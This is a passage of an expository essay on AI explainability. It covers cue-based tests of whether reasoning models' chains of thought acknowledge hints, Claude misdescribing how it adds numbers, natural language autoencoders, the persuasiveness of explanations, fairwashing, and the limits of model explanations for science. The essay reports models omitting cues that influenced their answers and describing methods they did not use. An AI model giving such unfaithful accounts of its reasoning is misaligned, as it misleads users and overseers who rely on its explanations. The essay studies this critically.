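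Young repeated the test on 12 open-weight reasoning models (models whose parameters anyone can download), the newest from early 2026. He used 498 questions on academic subjects and his own versions of the six cues. Claude Sonnet 4 judged whether each chain contained an acknowledgement that the answer relied on the cue. Acknowledgement rates ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, and were not consistently higher for larger models. The rates also varied widely with the kind of cue.

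| Cue for the wrong answer | Answers that switched | Chains that acknowledged the cue |
|---|---|---|
| The model supposedly chose it in an earlier conversation | 650 | 35.5% |
| A Stanford professor believes it | 2,034 | 53.9% |
| It appears in an answer key attached to the question | 1,531 | 69.9% |
| An automatic grading system expects it | 2,829 | 77.7% |
| Someone got it through unauthorised access to the answers | 3,232 | 79.4% |

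The sixth cue, which put the wrong answer first among the options, rarely changed an answer, so Young left it out of this comparison.

These rates are much higher than Anthropic's, but they don't show that reasoning models now describe their reasoning more accurately. The same model, DeepSeek-R1, had a rate of 39% in Anthropic's study and 74.8% in Young's. Young's possible explanations for the difference are that his cues were more explicit, that the company hosting the model had updated it, and that his judge used a broader definition of acknowledgment.

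The method of counting matters just as much. Young also used a second method, which accepted any chain containing certain key phrases and sent the rest to a panel of three other models. For the professor's opinion, this method gave a rate of 97.3%, while the Claude judge gave 53.9%. Nearly all the chains apparently mentioned the professor, but the judge classified only about half as treating the opinion as a reason for the answer. A chain that mentions the professor and then argues for the same answer on other grounds counts as accurate under the second method but not under the judge's.

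Users who read only the final answer will usually not find out about the cue. In a rougher count based on keywords, about 87.5% of the chains referred to the cue, but only 28.6% of the final answers did. For OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93% and 0%. Young takes this as a sign that the models suppress the information. A simpler explanation is that the questions asked for one option, so the models kept their final answers short.

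### What does a missing cue show?

*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues that a written explanation compresses the model's reasoning, so nobody should expect it to include every influence. Some explanations that fail the cue test by omitting the cue may therefore be incomplete rather than inaccurate. In this view, an explanation has enough detail if an observer could use it to reach the same prediction as the model, which may be possible without any mention of the cue.

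The omission is more serious the more the cue contributed to the answer. Suppose a model has a 45% chance of choosing option C without the cue and a 60% chance with it. The reasons in the chain of thought may account for most of the model's preference for C. If the cue raises the chance from 2% to 97%, those reasons account for almost none of it. The standard test can treat both cases alike because it records only that the answer switched. Measuring the change in probability, as the researchers did with the edited photographs, would distinguish them.

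In other cases, the cue may have had nothing to do with the switch, and an explanation is not inaccurate for leaving out a cue that had no effect. Herrewijnen and colleagues point out that a language model can give different answers to the same question, and that deleting a comma may be enough to change an answer. Young used settings that reduce this variation but don't always eliminate it, and he asked each question only once without a cue. Each cue was tested 5,976 times (498 questions for each of 12 models). If 2% of answers moved to the suggested option by accident, that would produce about 120 false cases. These would hardly matter for the professor's opinion, but they would make up nearly a fifth of the 650 cases for the supposed earlier conversation, and excluding them could raise the rate from 35.5% to about 44%.

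These objections make the exact rates doubtful, but they don't make the omissions harmless. As Shanklin and colleagues argued about feature attributions, whether an explanation is accurate depends on what it is meant to show. The juggler chain is accurate as a record that the model used the step "half of 16 is 8", but not as an account of why the model answered 8 instead of 4. People who ask for an explanation usually want to know why the model gave its answer, so the chain would mislead them.

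There is also good evidence that models' explanations are informative. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* tested whether they help an observer, another language model, predict a model's answers to related questions. The explanations raised the observer's accuracy for every model tested, by 3.8 to 10.8 percentage points, and corrected between 11% and 36.5% of the predictions it would otherwise have got wrong. The researchers reached the same conclusion when they used chains of thought. Even the most helpful explanations, however, left nearly two-thirds of the observer's mistakes uncorrected.

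An explanation can do well on a prediction test and badly on the cue test because the two tests may involve different questions. A chain that says "half of 16 is 8" could help an observer predict that the model will also halve 20 correctly. But if the next question is the same puzzle without the expert's note, an observer who relied on the chain would expect 8, and the model would answer 4. Prediction tests will reveal an omitted cue only if researchers add or remove that cue in the questions.

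Some explanations are inaccurate even without a cue in the prompt. Iván Arcuschin and colleagues asked models pairs of questions such as "Is X greater than Y?" and "Is Y greater than X?" If a model answers "yes" to both and gives a separate argument for each answer, at least one argument is factually wrong. The pattern also suggests that a preference for "yes" affected the answers, though this preference appears in neither argument.

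### How Claude adds 36 and 59

All these tests compare explanations with a model's outputs. In 2025, Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic compared an explanation with the model's internal computation. They traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59 and found two parallel paths. One estimated that the answer was near 92. The other worked out that the last digit was 5, because numbers ending in 6 and 9 add up to a number ending in 5. Together, these paths led to 95.

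When the researchers asked Claude how it had got the answer, Claude said it had added 6 and 9 to get 15, carried the 1, and then added the tens, as taught in schools. The researchers found a different method inside the model. They suggest that Claude learned to explain addition from people's written explanations, and separately learned to do addition in whatever way worked during training. Similarly, the shoppers who said they had chosen identical stockings for their quality gave the usual reason for such a choice.

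The evidence for the two paths comes from tracing the computation through a second network, which the researchers trained to imitate parts of the original model and built so that people could read its components. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* warns that a trace like this describes the second network, and holds for the original only as far as the two work alike. Researchers can check whether it holds by altering the original. In the Dallas example, they replaced the model's internal pattern for "Texas" with one for "California", and it answered "Sacramento" instead of "Austin". If the trace had been wrong about the role of "Texas", the replacement probably would not have had this effect.

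The addition case involves one small model, which explained its method after answering. If Claude had written out the school method first, it might have used the written digits to reach its answer, and its description could have been accurate. Still, the case shows that when a model gives a correct answer and describes a correct method, this is no evidence that it used that method.

### Descriptions of a model's internal activity

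Since self-explanations can be wrong, researchers have tried to generate explanations directly from a model's internal activity. In 2026 Anthropic introduced *natural language autoencoders*, which use two modified copies of the model they are studying. One copy receives the list of numbers that records the model's activity at one layer and turns it into a short English description. The other copy reads only the description and tries to recover the numbers. Training rewards descriptions that allow a close reconstruction:

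error = (original activity − reconstructed activity)², summed over all the numbers

For three Claude models, the reconstructions captured about 60–80% of the variation in the original activity.

*Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* argues that a description can earn a high score without being true. Suppose a state is described as responding to apologetic words such as "unfortunately" and representing the model's decision to soften bad news. The second copy may be able to recover the numbers from the part about the words alone. The part about softening bad news could then be false, missing, or replaced with a claim that the model is estimating the reader's social class, with little effect on the score. The description would still identify the state, but it would not explain what the state does.

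Anthropic's own measurements give this argument some support. The researchers removed individual claims about the input text from the descriptions and measured how much worse the reconstruction became. Removing true claims worsened it more than removing false ones, but false claims about a related subject helped more than false claims about an unrelated one. Both trends were weak, and the rate of invented details did not fall during training. The researchers did not test claims about what the model was doing with the text, which matter more for an explanation.

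The descriptions can still lead to discoveries. When Claude was about to write the second line of a rhyming couplet, they suggested that it planned to end on "rabbit". The researchers changed "rabbit" to "mouse" in the description, reconstructed the state from each version, and used the difference to alter the model's activity. About half the time, the line then ended on "mouse". Altering the model thus provided evidence that the state influences the rhyme, which the reconstruction score alone could not have done. The researchers recommend looking for themes that recur across descriptions and confirming them by other methods. Confirmation is hardest when investigating whether a model has a hidden aim, because there may be no independent record to check.

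### How convincing are explanations of wrong answers?

Palod and colleagues tested how explanations affect people who can't check an answer themselves. They showed each high-school graduate in five groups of 25 eight difficult problems from an Indian engineering entrance exam, with answers from DeepSeek-R1. Half the answers were wrong, and participants earned a bonus for each answer they judged correctly.

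| What participants saw with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing else | 60.4% | 54.2% |
| R1's chain of thought | 75.0% | 54.0% |
| A summary of the chain | 66.0% | 51.0% |
| An argument that the answer was right | 74.0% | 58.0% |
| Arguments for and against the answer | 67.7% | 46.9% |

The paper concludes that chains of thought and one-sided arguments increase acceptance of both right and wrong answers, but its figures don't support this for wrong answers. People who saw the chain accepted almost exactly as many wrong answers as people who saw no explanation. The one-sided argument raised the figure by less than four points, which could easily be due to chance with about 100 wrong answers per group. The evidence is clearer that chains and one-sided arguments led people to accept more right answers. Arguments on both sides look promising,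 but a drop of seven points could also be due to chance in groups this small.

Participants said the one-sided argument helped them understand how the AI had reached its answer in 83% of cases, compared with 56.5% for the chain of thought R1 had generated before answering. But a different model, DeepSeek V3, had written the one-sided arguments afterwards from R1's answers. Participants therefore thought they had learned more about R1's reasoning from another model's justification than from R1's own chain of thought.

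The effect on wrong answers was larger in the dermatology study, where written explanations led lay people to follow the AI more even when it was mistaken. *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026) also found that persuasive explanations seemed to make people rely more on an AI's predictions, without making their decisions meaningfully more accurate. People who saw only the prediction already relied on it more when it was right than when it was wrong. With persuasive explanations, fewer people did better than the AI.

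Language models can change people's minds even about everyday matters. In *Arguments that Alter Minds*, Palta, Wiegreffe and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o write arguments for and against a right and a wrong answer to each of 100 common-sense questions. One question was where someone without a car might listen to talk radio in private. GPT-4o argued for "bedroom" by saying that a bedroom is private, and against it by saying that many people share one. People then rated how plausible the answers were, from 1 (impossible) to 5 (very likely).

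Arguments for wrong answers raised those answers' average rating by 0.47 points on one set of questions and 0.45 on the other. Arguments against right answers lowered the average rating of those answers by more than a point. Arguments for right answers also lowered their ratings, perhaps because defending something obvious makes it seem doubtful. The ratings without arguments came from an earlier study, so differences between the two studies' participants may account for some of these changes.

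GPT-4o wrote these arguments on request and was not explaining its own answers. But the experiment shows that one model can write persuasive text on either side of a question. A convincing case for "bedroom" is weak evidence that "bedroom" is right, and it doesn't show why a model would choose that answer.

### Treating self-explanations as arguments

Herrewijnen and colleagues propose that people evaluate a model's self-explanations as arguments instead of reading them as records of how it reached its answer. A medical system could present the evidence for and against several diagnoses and leave the decision to the doctor. Different models could generate arguments for different views, so that people consider more possibilities before deciding. Models could also translate the output of other explanation methods into ordinary language, with a separate check that the translation hasn't added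 or distorted anything.

They call a self-explanation *actionable* if it helps someone make a better-informed decision or take effective action. They also write that nobody can safely act on an unfaithful explanation, which seems to conflict with the advice to treat explanations as arguments. The two are consistent only if the argument is about something the user can check. A doctor can use an X-ray to check an argument about a patient, but not a claim about what the model relied on.

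## Does an accurate explanation of a model tell us how the world works?

An accurate explanation of a model shows which patterns the model uses to make its predictions. It doesn't, by itself, show how the world works, because those patterns may not reflect causes. To find out whether they do, people need evidence from outside the model, such as an experiment or a well-supported theory.

*Explainable AI* (2026) presents methods such as SHAP as ways to measure the causal influence of a model's inputs and to uncover causal mechanisms. *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (2026) argues that these methods by default explain the model, not the world, and that words such as "reasons" and "decision factors" encourage people to confuse the two. Part of the disagreement comes from the phrase "causal influence". In the invented X-ray classifier, removing the scanner mark lowers the estimated probability of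 pneumonia, so the mark does cause the high estimate, though it doesn't cause pneumonia.

### Oh and Jin's argument

Oh and Jin argue that a reliable model and an accurate explanation of it are not enough to justify a claim about how a phenomenon works.

1. Researchers compare a model's predictions with what actually happened. If the two match, the model is reliable.
2. They compare an explanation with the model. If these match, the explanation is accurate.
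3. Scientists usually want to know the phenomenon's *structure*, meaning its causes, its mechanism, or what would happen if something changed.
4. The prediction check uses only the phenomenon's outcomes, and the accuracy check uses only the model. Neither uses any information about structure.
5. Two models can therefore do equally well on both checks even if only one of them works as the phenomenon does. No way of combining the results will show which one it is.

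Oh and Jin support this with three cases. In each, the model's predictions hold more widely than in the one before.

In 2021, Alex DeGrave and colleagues trained networks to detect covid-19 from chest X-rays. Saliency maps correctly showed that the networks relied partly on the markers labelling the left or right side of the body, the edges of the image and the outline of the heart. Swapping a side marker between a positive and a negative film changed the output far more than swapping a random patch of the same size. The markers predicted the diagnosis only because the positive and negative films came from different sources. At new hospitals, the networks lost about half their performance. The maps displayed the markers in the same way as lung opacities, so researchers needed to know where the films came from and what radiologists look for to see that the markers were irrelevant to the disease.

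*Explainable AI* also holds that a model offers limited scientific insight if it fails under new conditions. Testing at new hospitals exposes a model that relies on side markers, but some irrelevant features might predict the diagnosis at every hospital researchers can reach. Oh and Jin suggest that the way staff position patients for an X-ray could be one such feature. Suppose sick patients everywhere lie one way and healthy patients another. A model that detects the position and a model that detects the disease will then make identical predictions on every X-ray, so collecting more X-rays won't tell the models apart. Researchers would need an X-ray of a sick patient positioned like a healthy one. To get it, they would have to edit an existing X-ray or find a ward that positions everyone alike, and either would require them to know something about the disease or the ward already.

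Finally, Oh and Jin imagine a model that is right about every possible input and uses no irrelevant features, but it could still work differently from the phenomenon. Sullivan (2022), in *Understanding from Machine Learning Models*, describes two programs that illustrate this, although she uses them for another purpose. Both calculate factorials, so both return 5,040 for 7 (7 × 6 × 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1). One keeps a running total as it multiplies. The other rewrites the factorial of 7 as 7 times the factorial of 6, then the factorial of 6 as 6 times the factorial of 5, and so on, and does no multiplication until it reaches 1. If a sealed machine also returned factorials, both programs would predict its output perfectly. Accurate explanations of the programs would describe two different methods, and at most one of them could be the machine's.

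A scientist might happen to have the program that works like the machine. Oh and Jin argue that her belief about the machine would then be true by luck, because the other program would have given her equally good evidence for a false belief.

They are right that the two checks can't prove a claim about structure. But good predictions can still make the claim more probable. Suppose a scientist thinks that 20% of the models in her field detect the disease itself and 80% rely on something else, and that half of these other models fail at new hospitals. If her model passes a test at new hospitals, the probability that it detects the disease rises from 20% to

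0.2 / (0.2 + 0.4) = 33%

Further tests could rule out more of the models that fail somewhere, but not models that rely on a feature that works everywhere. The original 20% also has to come from knowledge of the field, which supports Oh and Jin's claim that the two checks are not enough on their own.

### Two inputs that are always equal

The problem can arise with a model simple enough to read at a glance. Suppose the lamp and the heater in a greenhouse share a switch, so seedlings always get as many hours of heat as of light. Three models estimate how many millimetres a seedling will grow in a month from its daily hours of each:

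growth = *a* × hours of light + *b* × hours of heat

| Weights (*a*, *b*) | What the weights suggest | 10 hours of both | 10 hours of light, no heat |
|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 0) | Only light matters | 20 mm | 20 mm |
| (1, 1) | Light and heat help equally | 20 mm | 10 mm |
| (5, −3) | Light helps a lot and heat stunts growth | 20 mm | 50 mm |

For each seedling in the greenhouse, the three models make the same prediction, because each pair of weights adds up to 2. Each explanation is accurate about its own model, but at most one can be true of the seedlings. To find out which, if any, is true, the gardener has to disconnect the heater. If the seedlings then grew 15 mm with 10 hours of light, all three models would be wrong.

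Any other pair of weights that adds up to 2 would fit the records equally well, so for any prediction about light without heat, there is a model that fits the records and makes that prediction. Scorzato (2024) makes this point about science in general in *Reliability and Interpretability in Science and Deep Learning*. However much data people collect, infinitely many models fit it, and for any new prediction, some of those models make it.

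Training software still returns a single model. Some programs select the weights with the smallest sum of squares, which here would be (1, 1). A gardener who read that light and heat help equally would then be learning how the program selects weights rather than what helps seedlings.

### Equally good models in materials science

Many real datasets contain closely related inputs, and good models trained on them can give conflicting explanations. In *Diverse Explanations From Data-Driven and Domain-Driven Perspectives in the Physical Sciences*, Li, Wang and Barnard (2024) compared three models that predicted a property of simulated palladium, gold and platinum nanoparticles. Two combined many decision trees, and the third was a neural network. The tree models each accounted for 74% of the variation and the network for 75%, and all three had the same average error. The tree models ranked the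 inputs similarly by importance, but the network's ranking was notably different. SHAP, integrated gradients and a third method also gave conflicting results for some of the network's inputs.

The researchers found similar conflicts among four models that predicted which of 1,513 compounds would block a particular enzyme. The models' accuracy ranged from 76.5% to 81.7%. For one molecule, LIME showed the same fragment counting towards the prediction in some models and against it in others, much as the contribution of heat changes sign in the greenhouse example.

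These models are less closely matched than the greenhouse models. The nanoparticle models left about a quarter of the variation unexplained, and the enzyme models made different predictions for individual molecules, so some of the explanations may differ because the models make different mistakes. Still, a scientist who had trained only one model would have had no sign that an equally good one led to a different explanation.

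Li and colleagues suggest exploring several good models, then choosing those that best match scientists' expectations and knowledge of the field. Comparing several models makes sense because an input that they all need is more likely to carry information that the other inputs lack. Choosing by expectation is riskier, for the reason Herman gave about explanations that suit their users. If a gardener picked the (1, 1) model because she already believed that heat helps, she couldn't then cite the model as evidence for that belief.

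### Why asthma lowered the predicted risk of death

Outside knowledge was essential in the study behind Lipton's example of a model that predicted a lower risk of dying for pneumonia patients who had asthma. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes the study, which began in the mid-1990s as an attempt to decide which pneumonia patients needed to be in hospital.

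The most accurate models were neural networks. On one dataset, the network had an AUC of 0.86, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression, which uses a weighted sum. AUC is the probability that a model ranks a random patient who died as higher-risk than a random survivor. The asthma rule came from a less accurate but readable program, and it reflected the hospitals' practice of sending patients with asthma straight to intensive care.

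In *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, a member of the team says the researchers questioned the rule themselves, which took no medical training, and asked the doctors about it at the next meeting. The doctors thought it was probably a true pattern and added that asthmatics also pay attention to their breathing and seek care sooner. People sometimes tell the story slightly differently, crediting doctors' disbelief with exposing the danger.

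The rule even described a kind of cause, because in these hospitals a history of asthma led to better treatment, which led to fewer deaths. But suppose that 5% of asthmatics with pneumonia die if they go to intensive care, and 25% die if they stay at home. A model trained on patients who went to intensive care will estimate a risk of 5%, which is correct as long as asthmatics keep going there. If the hospital sends them home because of this low estimate, their risk rises to 25%.

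The team knew several ways to correct how the neural networks handled asthma, but decided not to use the networks because nobody could tell what else they had learned. For example, if pregnant women had also received unusually aggressive care, the networks might have learned to rate them as low-risk. The team chose logistic regression, which had learned the same pattern about asthma but let the researchers change the weight it gave asthma.

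Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues used records of 14,199 patients from the same project to train a generalised additive model (one curve per input), with a few extra terms for pairs of inputs. This model learned the asthma pattern too, and it gave lower risks to patients with chronic lung disease or a history of chest pain. The researchers suspected that these patients had also received earlier or more aggressive care. Patients without a blood urea measurement got a lower risk as well, probably because doctors tend not to order the test for people who seem healthy.

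The curves described the model accurately, but deciding which ones to change required medical knowledge. Caruana and colleagues suggest removing the asthma term or redrawing it so that asthma raises the risk. The records are a poor guide to how much the risk should rise, since they mostly describe asthmatics who had received intensive care.

Researchers can also build causal assumptions into a model before training it. Oh and Jin accept that an accurate explanation of such a model might describe real causes, but point out that the researchers would have put those causes into the model themselves.

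### HDL cholesterol and heart attacks

People looked into the asthma rule because it was hard to believe, but a more believable pattern can mislead experts for decades. High-density lipoprotein (HDL) carries cholesterol in the blood, and people with more of it tend to have fewer heart attacks. In 1977 Tavia Gordon and colleagues reported this for 2,815 people in Framingham, Massachusetts, and called HDL a protective factor in the title of their paper. Researchers also had a plausible mechanism, because HDL can carry cholesterol from artery walls to the liver.

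Doctors still use HDL to estimate the risk of heart disease. An accurate explanation of a patient's low estimate might be that her high HDL reduced it. Many experts went further and expected drugs that raise HDL to prevent heart attacks.

In a trial of 15,067 patients that Philip Barter and colleagues published in 2007, the drug torcetrapib raised HDL by 72%, but patients who took it had a 25% higher rate of major cardiovascular events and a 58% higher rate of death. Torcetrapib also raised blood pressure, which could have hidden a benefit from the higher HDL. But in 2012 Gregory Schwartz and colleagues reported that another drug, dalcetrapib, raised HDL by about a third in a trial of 15,871 patients without reducing cardiovascular events.

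Genetic evidence supported the same conclusion. Also in 2012, Benjamin Voight and colleagues studied people with a gene variant that raises HDL. If HDL were protective, these people should have had about a 13% lower risk of a heart attack, but their risk was no lower than other people's. A later HDL-raising drug, anacetrapib, prevented some heart attacks, but probably because it also lowered harmful forms of cholesterol. HDL may still protect people in some way that its blood level doesn't reflect.

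LDL, the other main carrier of cholesterol, also predicts heart disease, and drugs that lower it do prevent heart attacks. A feature attribution would give HDL and LDL the same kind of number, so a doctor couldn't tell from the numbers that LDL is worth treating and HDL is not.

### What a reliable model can still show

A doctor can reasonably use HDL to estimate a patient's risk without knowing why it predicts heart disease. The philosopher Juan Durán defends this kind of trust with computational reliabilism, the theory that people can be justified in believing a model's output if a reliable process produced it, even if they can't follow the process. *In Defence of Post-hoc Explainability* (Oh, 2024) lists the signs of reliability that Durán proposes, including sound technical design, the use of scientific theories and expert assessment, and acceptance by scientific communities. Oh and Jin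 agree with Durán about predictions and object only when someone uses a record of good predictions to support a claim about mechanism.

A model can also help scientists learn about associations. *Scientific Inference With Interpretable Machine Learning* (Freiesleben, Molnar and colleagues, 2022) recommends starting with a question about the world and then working out whether an ideal model could answer it. In the paper's example, an imagined researcher, Laura, wants to know how students' maths grades relate to their Portuguese grades. She trains a neural network on all the recorded information about each student. Its average squared error is 8.9, compared with 16.0 for a linear model that uses only the Portuguese grade.

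None of the network's weights corresponds to anything about students. But a model that minimised the squared error perfectly would return the average maths grade of students with the same recorded characteristics, and Laura's network approximates that model. She can therefore average its predictions over students with the same Portuguese grade:

expected maths grade at *g* = average of *m*(*x*) over students *x* whose Portuguese grade is *g*

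Here *m*(*x*) is the network's prediction for student *x*. Laura also calculates margins of error. Her estimates are fairly certain for Portuguese grades between 8 and 17 on a scale of 0 to 20, but not outside this range, where she has few students.

In the greenhouse, the same method gives the same answer for all three models. Each model's average prediction for seedlings that got 10 hours of light is 20 mm, because those seedlings also got 10 hours of heat. The models give the same association between light and growth, and differ only in their predictions of what would happen if someone disconnected the heater. Freiesleben and colleagues say that their method reveals associations, and that causal conclusions need further assumptions. This is compatible with the argument of Oh and Jin, who don't count predictive regularities as structure.

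Freiesleben and colleagues also think that researchers often confuse learning about the world with auditing a model. An auditor may want to know how a model responds to inputs that never occur, such as light without heat. Those responses may not teach a scientist anything about the world. An explanation method that varies light and heat separately could therefore help the auditor but mislead the scientist.

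### Possible and actual explanations

Sullivan argues that even an opaque model can help people understand a phenomenon if enough outside evidence connects the two. She calls a lack of such evidence *link uncertainty*.

Sullivan's main illustration is Thomas Schelling's model of segregated neighbourhoods, which he originally ran with coins on a checkerboard. Two types of coin stand for people of different races. If more than 70% of a coin's neighbours are of the other type, it moves to the nearest empty square. Eventually the board becomes segregated. The model shows that mild individual preferences could produce segregation without racist institutions, which makes it a *how-possibly* explanation. To give a *how-actually* explanation of segregation in a real city, researchers also need evidence that such preferences led people there to move. They found limited evidence years later, which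 they could not have obtained by studying the path of each coin. Jensen (2026), in *Uncertainties about Link Uncertainty*, describes Sullivan's argument as an analogy between machine-learning models and scientific toy models.

Sullivan then compares three neural networks that she considers equally opaque:

- One recognises melanoma in photographs of skin. Doctors already have extensive evidence connecting the appearance of moles with cancer, so she thinks the network can help explain why a particular mole needs a biopsy.
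- Deep Patient predicts diseases from medical records. It had unexpected trouble with uncomplicated diabetes, perhaps because doctors routinely screen for it, which suggests that the network partly tracks doctors' decisions to order tests. Sullivan thinks it mainly provides hypotheses.
- The third network guesses from dating-site photographs whether someone is gay, with an AUC of 0.91 for men when it has five pictures of each person. Its makers took this as support for a theory about hormones before birth. But the network also used grooming and the conventions of profile pictures, which have nothing to do with those hormones.

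Since the networks are equally opaque but differ in how much they help people understand, Sullivan concludes that link uncertainty is the main obstacle.

The comparison shows that outside evidence matters, but not that opacity is harmless. Most of the understanding in the melanoma example comes from dermatology, and doctors would have it without the network. Sullivan also relies on saliency maps to rule out unsuitable models, such as the classifier that recognised wolves by the snow. If a map misdescribes the network, as some do, researchers may look for outside evidence about the wrong feature.

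Oh and Jin accept a limited version of Sullivan's view, in which an accurate explanation of a reliable model can suggest how a phenomenon might work. They add that the suggestion becomes a serious hypothesis only if it fits existing theory, agrees with evidence from better-understood systems, or can be tested by experiment. Many suggestions will be testable. For example, a gardener can test whether heat stunts growth by disconnecting the heater, even if the idea came from an arbitrary choice of weights.

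Oh's earlier paper was more optimistic, and called explanations "our primary epistemic window" into complex phenomena. Oh and Jin now say their three cases share the mistake of treating an explanation as a window onto the phenomenon. The practical advice has changed less, because the earlier paper also required scientists to test what the explanations suggested.

Oh and Jin leave open how much outside evidence is needed to turn a possible explanation into an actual one. The idea that raising HDL would prevent heart attacks had a long record of good predictions and a plausible mechanism, but it failed in trials.

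## When is a convincing explanation enough, and when must it be accurate?

A convincing explanation is enough if someone can check its claims without knowing how the model works, as a doctor can check a claim about a patient. An explanation must accurately describe the model if people will use it to repair the model, audit it or challenge one of its decisions. Researchers disagree about whether developers should also score explanations on how well they match experts' reasoning. European law requires explanations that people can understand. Its wording makes a false explanation hard to defend but leaves organisations room to omit information.

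### What each use requires

A doctor making a diagnosis needs help accepting a model's right answers and rejecting its wrong ones. Jin, Li and Hamarneh (2023), in *Why is plausibility surprisingly problematic as an XAI criterion?*, examine when explanations can provide this help ("XAI" stands for explainable AI). Suppose the doctor either accepts the model's answer or ignores it and decides alone, and that her mistakes are unrelated to the model's. Then

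team accuracy = *ap* + *a*(1 − *p*)*h* + (1 − *a*)(1 − *q*)*h*

where *a* is the model's accuracy, *h* is the doctor's, *p* is the share of the model's right answers that she accepts, and *q* is the share of its wrong answers that she accepts. If the model is right 80% of the time and the doctor 70%, and convincing explanations lead her to accept 90% of all its answers, the two together are right 79% of the time. The model alone would do slightly better. If she still accepts 90% of the right answers but only 40% of the wrong ones, they are right 86% of the time.

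Jin, Li and Hamarneh prove that a doctor using a model can't outperform both the doctor alone and the model alone if the model's explanations are equally plausible for right and wrong answers. Explanations can therefore help her decide only if they are more convincing when the model is right, but they don't have to describe the model accurately. If an explanation points to an opacity on an X-ray, the doctor can look for it, and finding it is useful even if the model didn't use it. She needs an accurate explanation only if she wants to know how the model will classify other patients' X-rays.

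An engineer looking for faults needs an accurate explanation, whether or not it sounds sensible. An explanation such as "because of the scanner mark" lets her see what to fix. Likewise, the researchers who found the asthma rule could act on it because a model had actually learned it.

Auditors who check for discrimination have a harder job, because the organisation that supplies the explanation may not want them to find any. In 2019 Ulrich Aïvodji and colleagues showed that a developer can search for explanations that make an unfair model look fair, which they called *fairwashing*. An auditor needs an accurate explanation and a way to confirm it, such as changing the recorded race of some applicants and running the model again. Even then, she may learn only that the model uses postcodes. She has to compare refusal rates to find out whether this leads the model to refuse more black applicants.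 Lilian Edwards and Michael Veale argued in *Slave to the Algorithm?* (2017) that auditing a system's inputs and outputs in this way could do more good than a right to an explanation.

People who contest a decision need to know what actually decided it. Suppose a bank refuses a loan because a credit bureau has confused the applicant with a bankrupt person of the same name. If the bank tells her about the bankruptcy, she can prove the mistake. But if it tells her that her card balances are too high, which may be true, she will pay them off, apply again and get another refusal. She has to understand the reason, but she doesn't have to find it reasonable, because an unreasonable reason may be her best argument against the decision.

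A scientist looking for hypotheses can be less strict about accuracy, because experiments will test whether the hypotheses are true. Even an inaccurate explanation might suggest a good hypothesis, although the model's success would then be no reason to prefer that hypothesis to a guess. Keeping only the believable explanations would be a mistake, since a surprising one may point to something scientists don't know yet.

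An explanation used for teaching often doesn't need to be accurate about the model that produced it. In *Leveraging generative AI for human understanding*, Meske, Brenne and colleagues (2026) interviewed six nursing staff in German home care, one of whom wanted videos showing how to apply a bandage. An AI tutor that explains bandaging has to be right about bandages, but not about how its own network produced the explanation. Meske and colleagues say it should be possible to trace the tutor's claims to their sources. If the lesson is about how a model works, the explanation has to be accurate about that model, though it can be simple.

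| Use | Does the reader have to find it convincing? | Does it have to be accurate about the model? | Does it have to be valid about the world? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helping a user decide | Yes, but less so when the model is wrong | Only if the user will apply it to other cases | Yes, and the user should be able to check it |
| Finding faults in a model | No | Yes | No, since an invalid reason may be the fault |
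| Auditing for discrimination | No | Yes, and it must not leave out improper factors | No, but the auditor also needs data on outcomes |
| Contesting a decision | No, but the person has to understand it | Yes | No, since an invalid reason is grounds for a challenge |
| Generating hypotheses | No | Preferably | Unknown until someone tests it |
| Teaching a subject | It helps | No | Yes |
| Teaching how a model works | It helps | Yes, but it can be simplified | No |

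### The case for rewarding believable explanations

Many researchers treat believability, usually called plausibility, as a mark of quality whatever the explanation is used for. Jin, Li and Hamarneh cite a review of 312 papers that introduced explanation methods. Of the 181 that evaluated their methods quantitatively, 68 measured plausibility, more than any other property. *Unifying VXAI* (2025), a review of ways to evaluate explanations, keeps plausibility as a criterion because it helps people accept and interpret them. *Understanding User Preferences in Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2023) calls plausibility necessary for every purpose. *Towards a Unified Framework for Evaluating Explanations* (2024) argues that plausibility helps people make sense of an explanation, so nobody can understand or use an implausible one.

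This last argument confuses understanding an explanation with agreeing with it. Jin, Li and Hamarneh give the example of a model that distinguishes bees from flies in photographs. A heat map alone is puzzling because it highlights the flower instead of the insect. If a caption adds that the model took the flower as a sign of a bee, people can understand the explanation even though they wouldn't identify a bee that way.

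A more practical argument is that clinicians won't use explanations that have nothing to do with how they think about patients. Brankovic, Cook and colleagues (2025), in *Clinician-informed XAI evaluation checklist with metrics (CLIX-M)*, offer developers and reviewers of medical AI a list of 14 items, based partly on a study of clinicians' views. Three items ask for ratings on four-point scales:

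- *domain relevance*, from "very irrelevant" to "very relevant"
- *coherence*, meaning agreement with medical knowledge and clinicians' reasoning
- *actionability*, meaning whether the explanation helps a clinician act

Brankovic and colleagues measure another item, *correctness*, by comparing explanations with the medical truth, just as one measures a model's predictions. For a heat map, this can mean checking whether it highlights the right part of the image. Despite its name, the item doesn't cover whether an explanation is accurate about the model.

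The invented X-ray classifier would do well on this checklist if its explanations were false. Doctors would probably rate the true explanation, "because of the scanner mark", as very irrelevant, very incoherent and not actionable, and it would also fail on correctness. The false one, "because of the opacity", would do well on all four items. For later items, developers are supposed to use explanations to look for bias and the causes of wrong predictions. This works only if the explanations are accurate, but none of the 14 items directly tests whether they are.

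Brankovic and colleagues also recommend that dashboards for clinicians mainly show variables that are highly relevant and actionable. Their example of a less useful variable is the time a patient has spent in hospital, which predicts deterioration but which clinicians can't change. If an alert depended mostly on this variable, the dashboard might show only minor factors, such as a slightly raised heart rate. The information would be accurate, but it would give a nurse the wrong idea of why the alert went off. The checklist allows developers to show less actionable variables as optional context, and they should do so when an alert depends mostly on one.

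Meske and colleagues make a more careful case for believable explanations. They contrast existing methods, which explain how an algorithm reached its decision, with what they call *Explanatory AI*, which explains why the decision makes sense. If a system recommends changing a patient's medication, SHAP might assign +0.12 to age, −0.08 to blood pressure and +0.15 to kidney function. A nurse would find an explanation of why people with weak kidneys need a different dose more useful.

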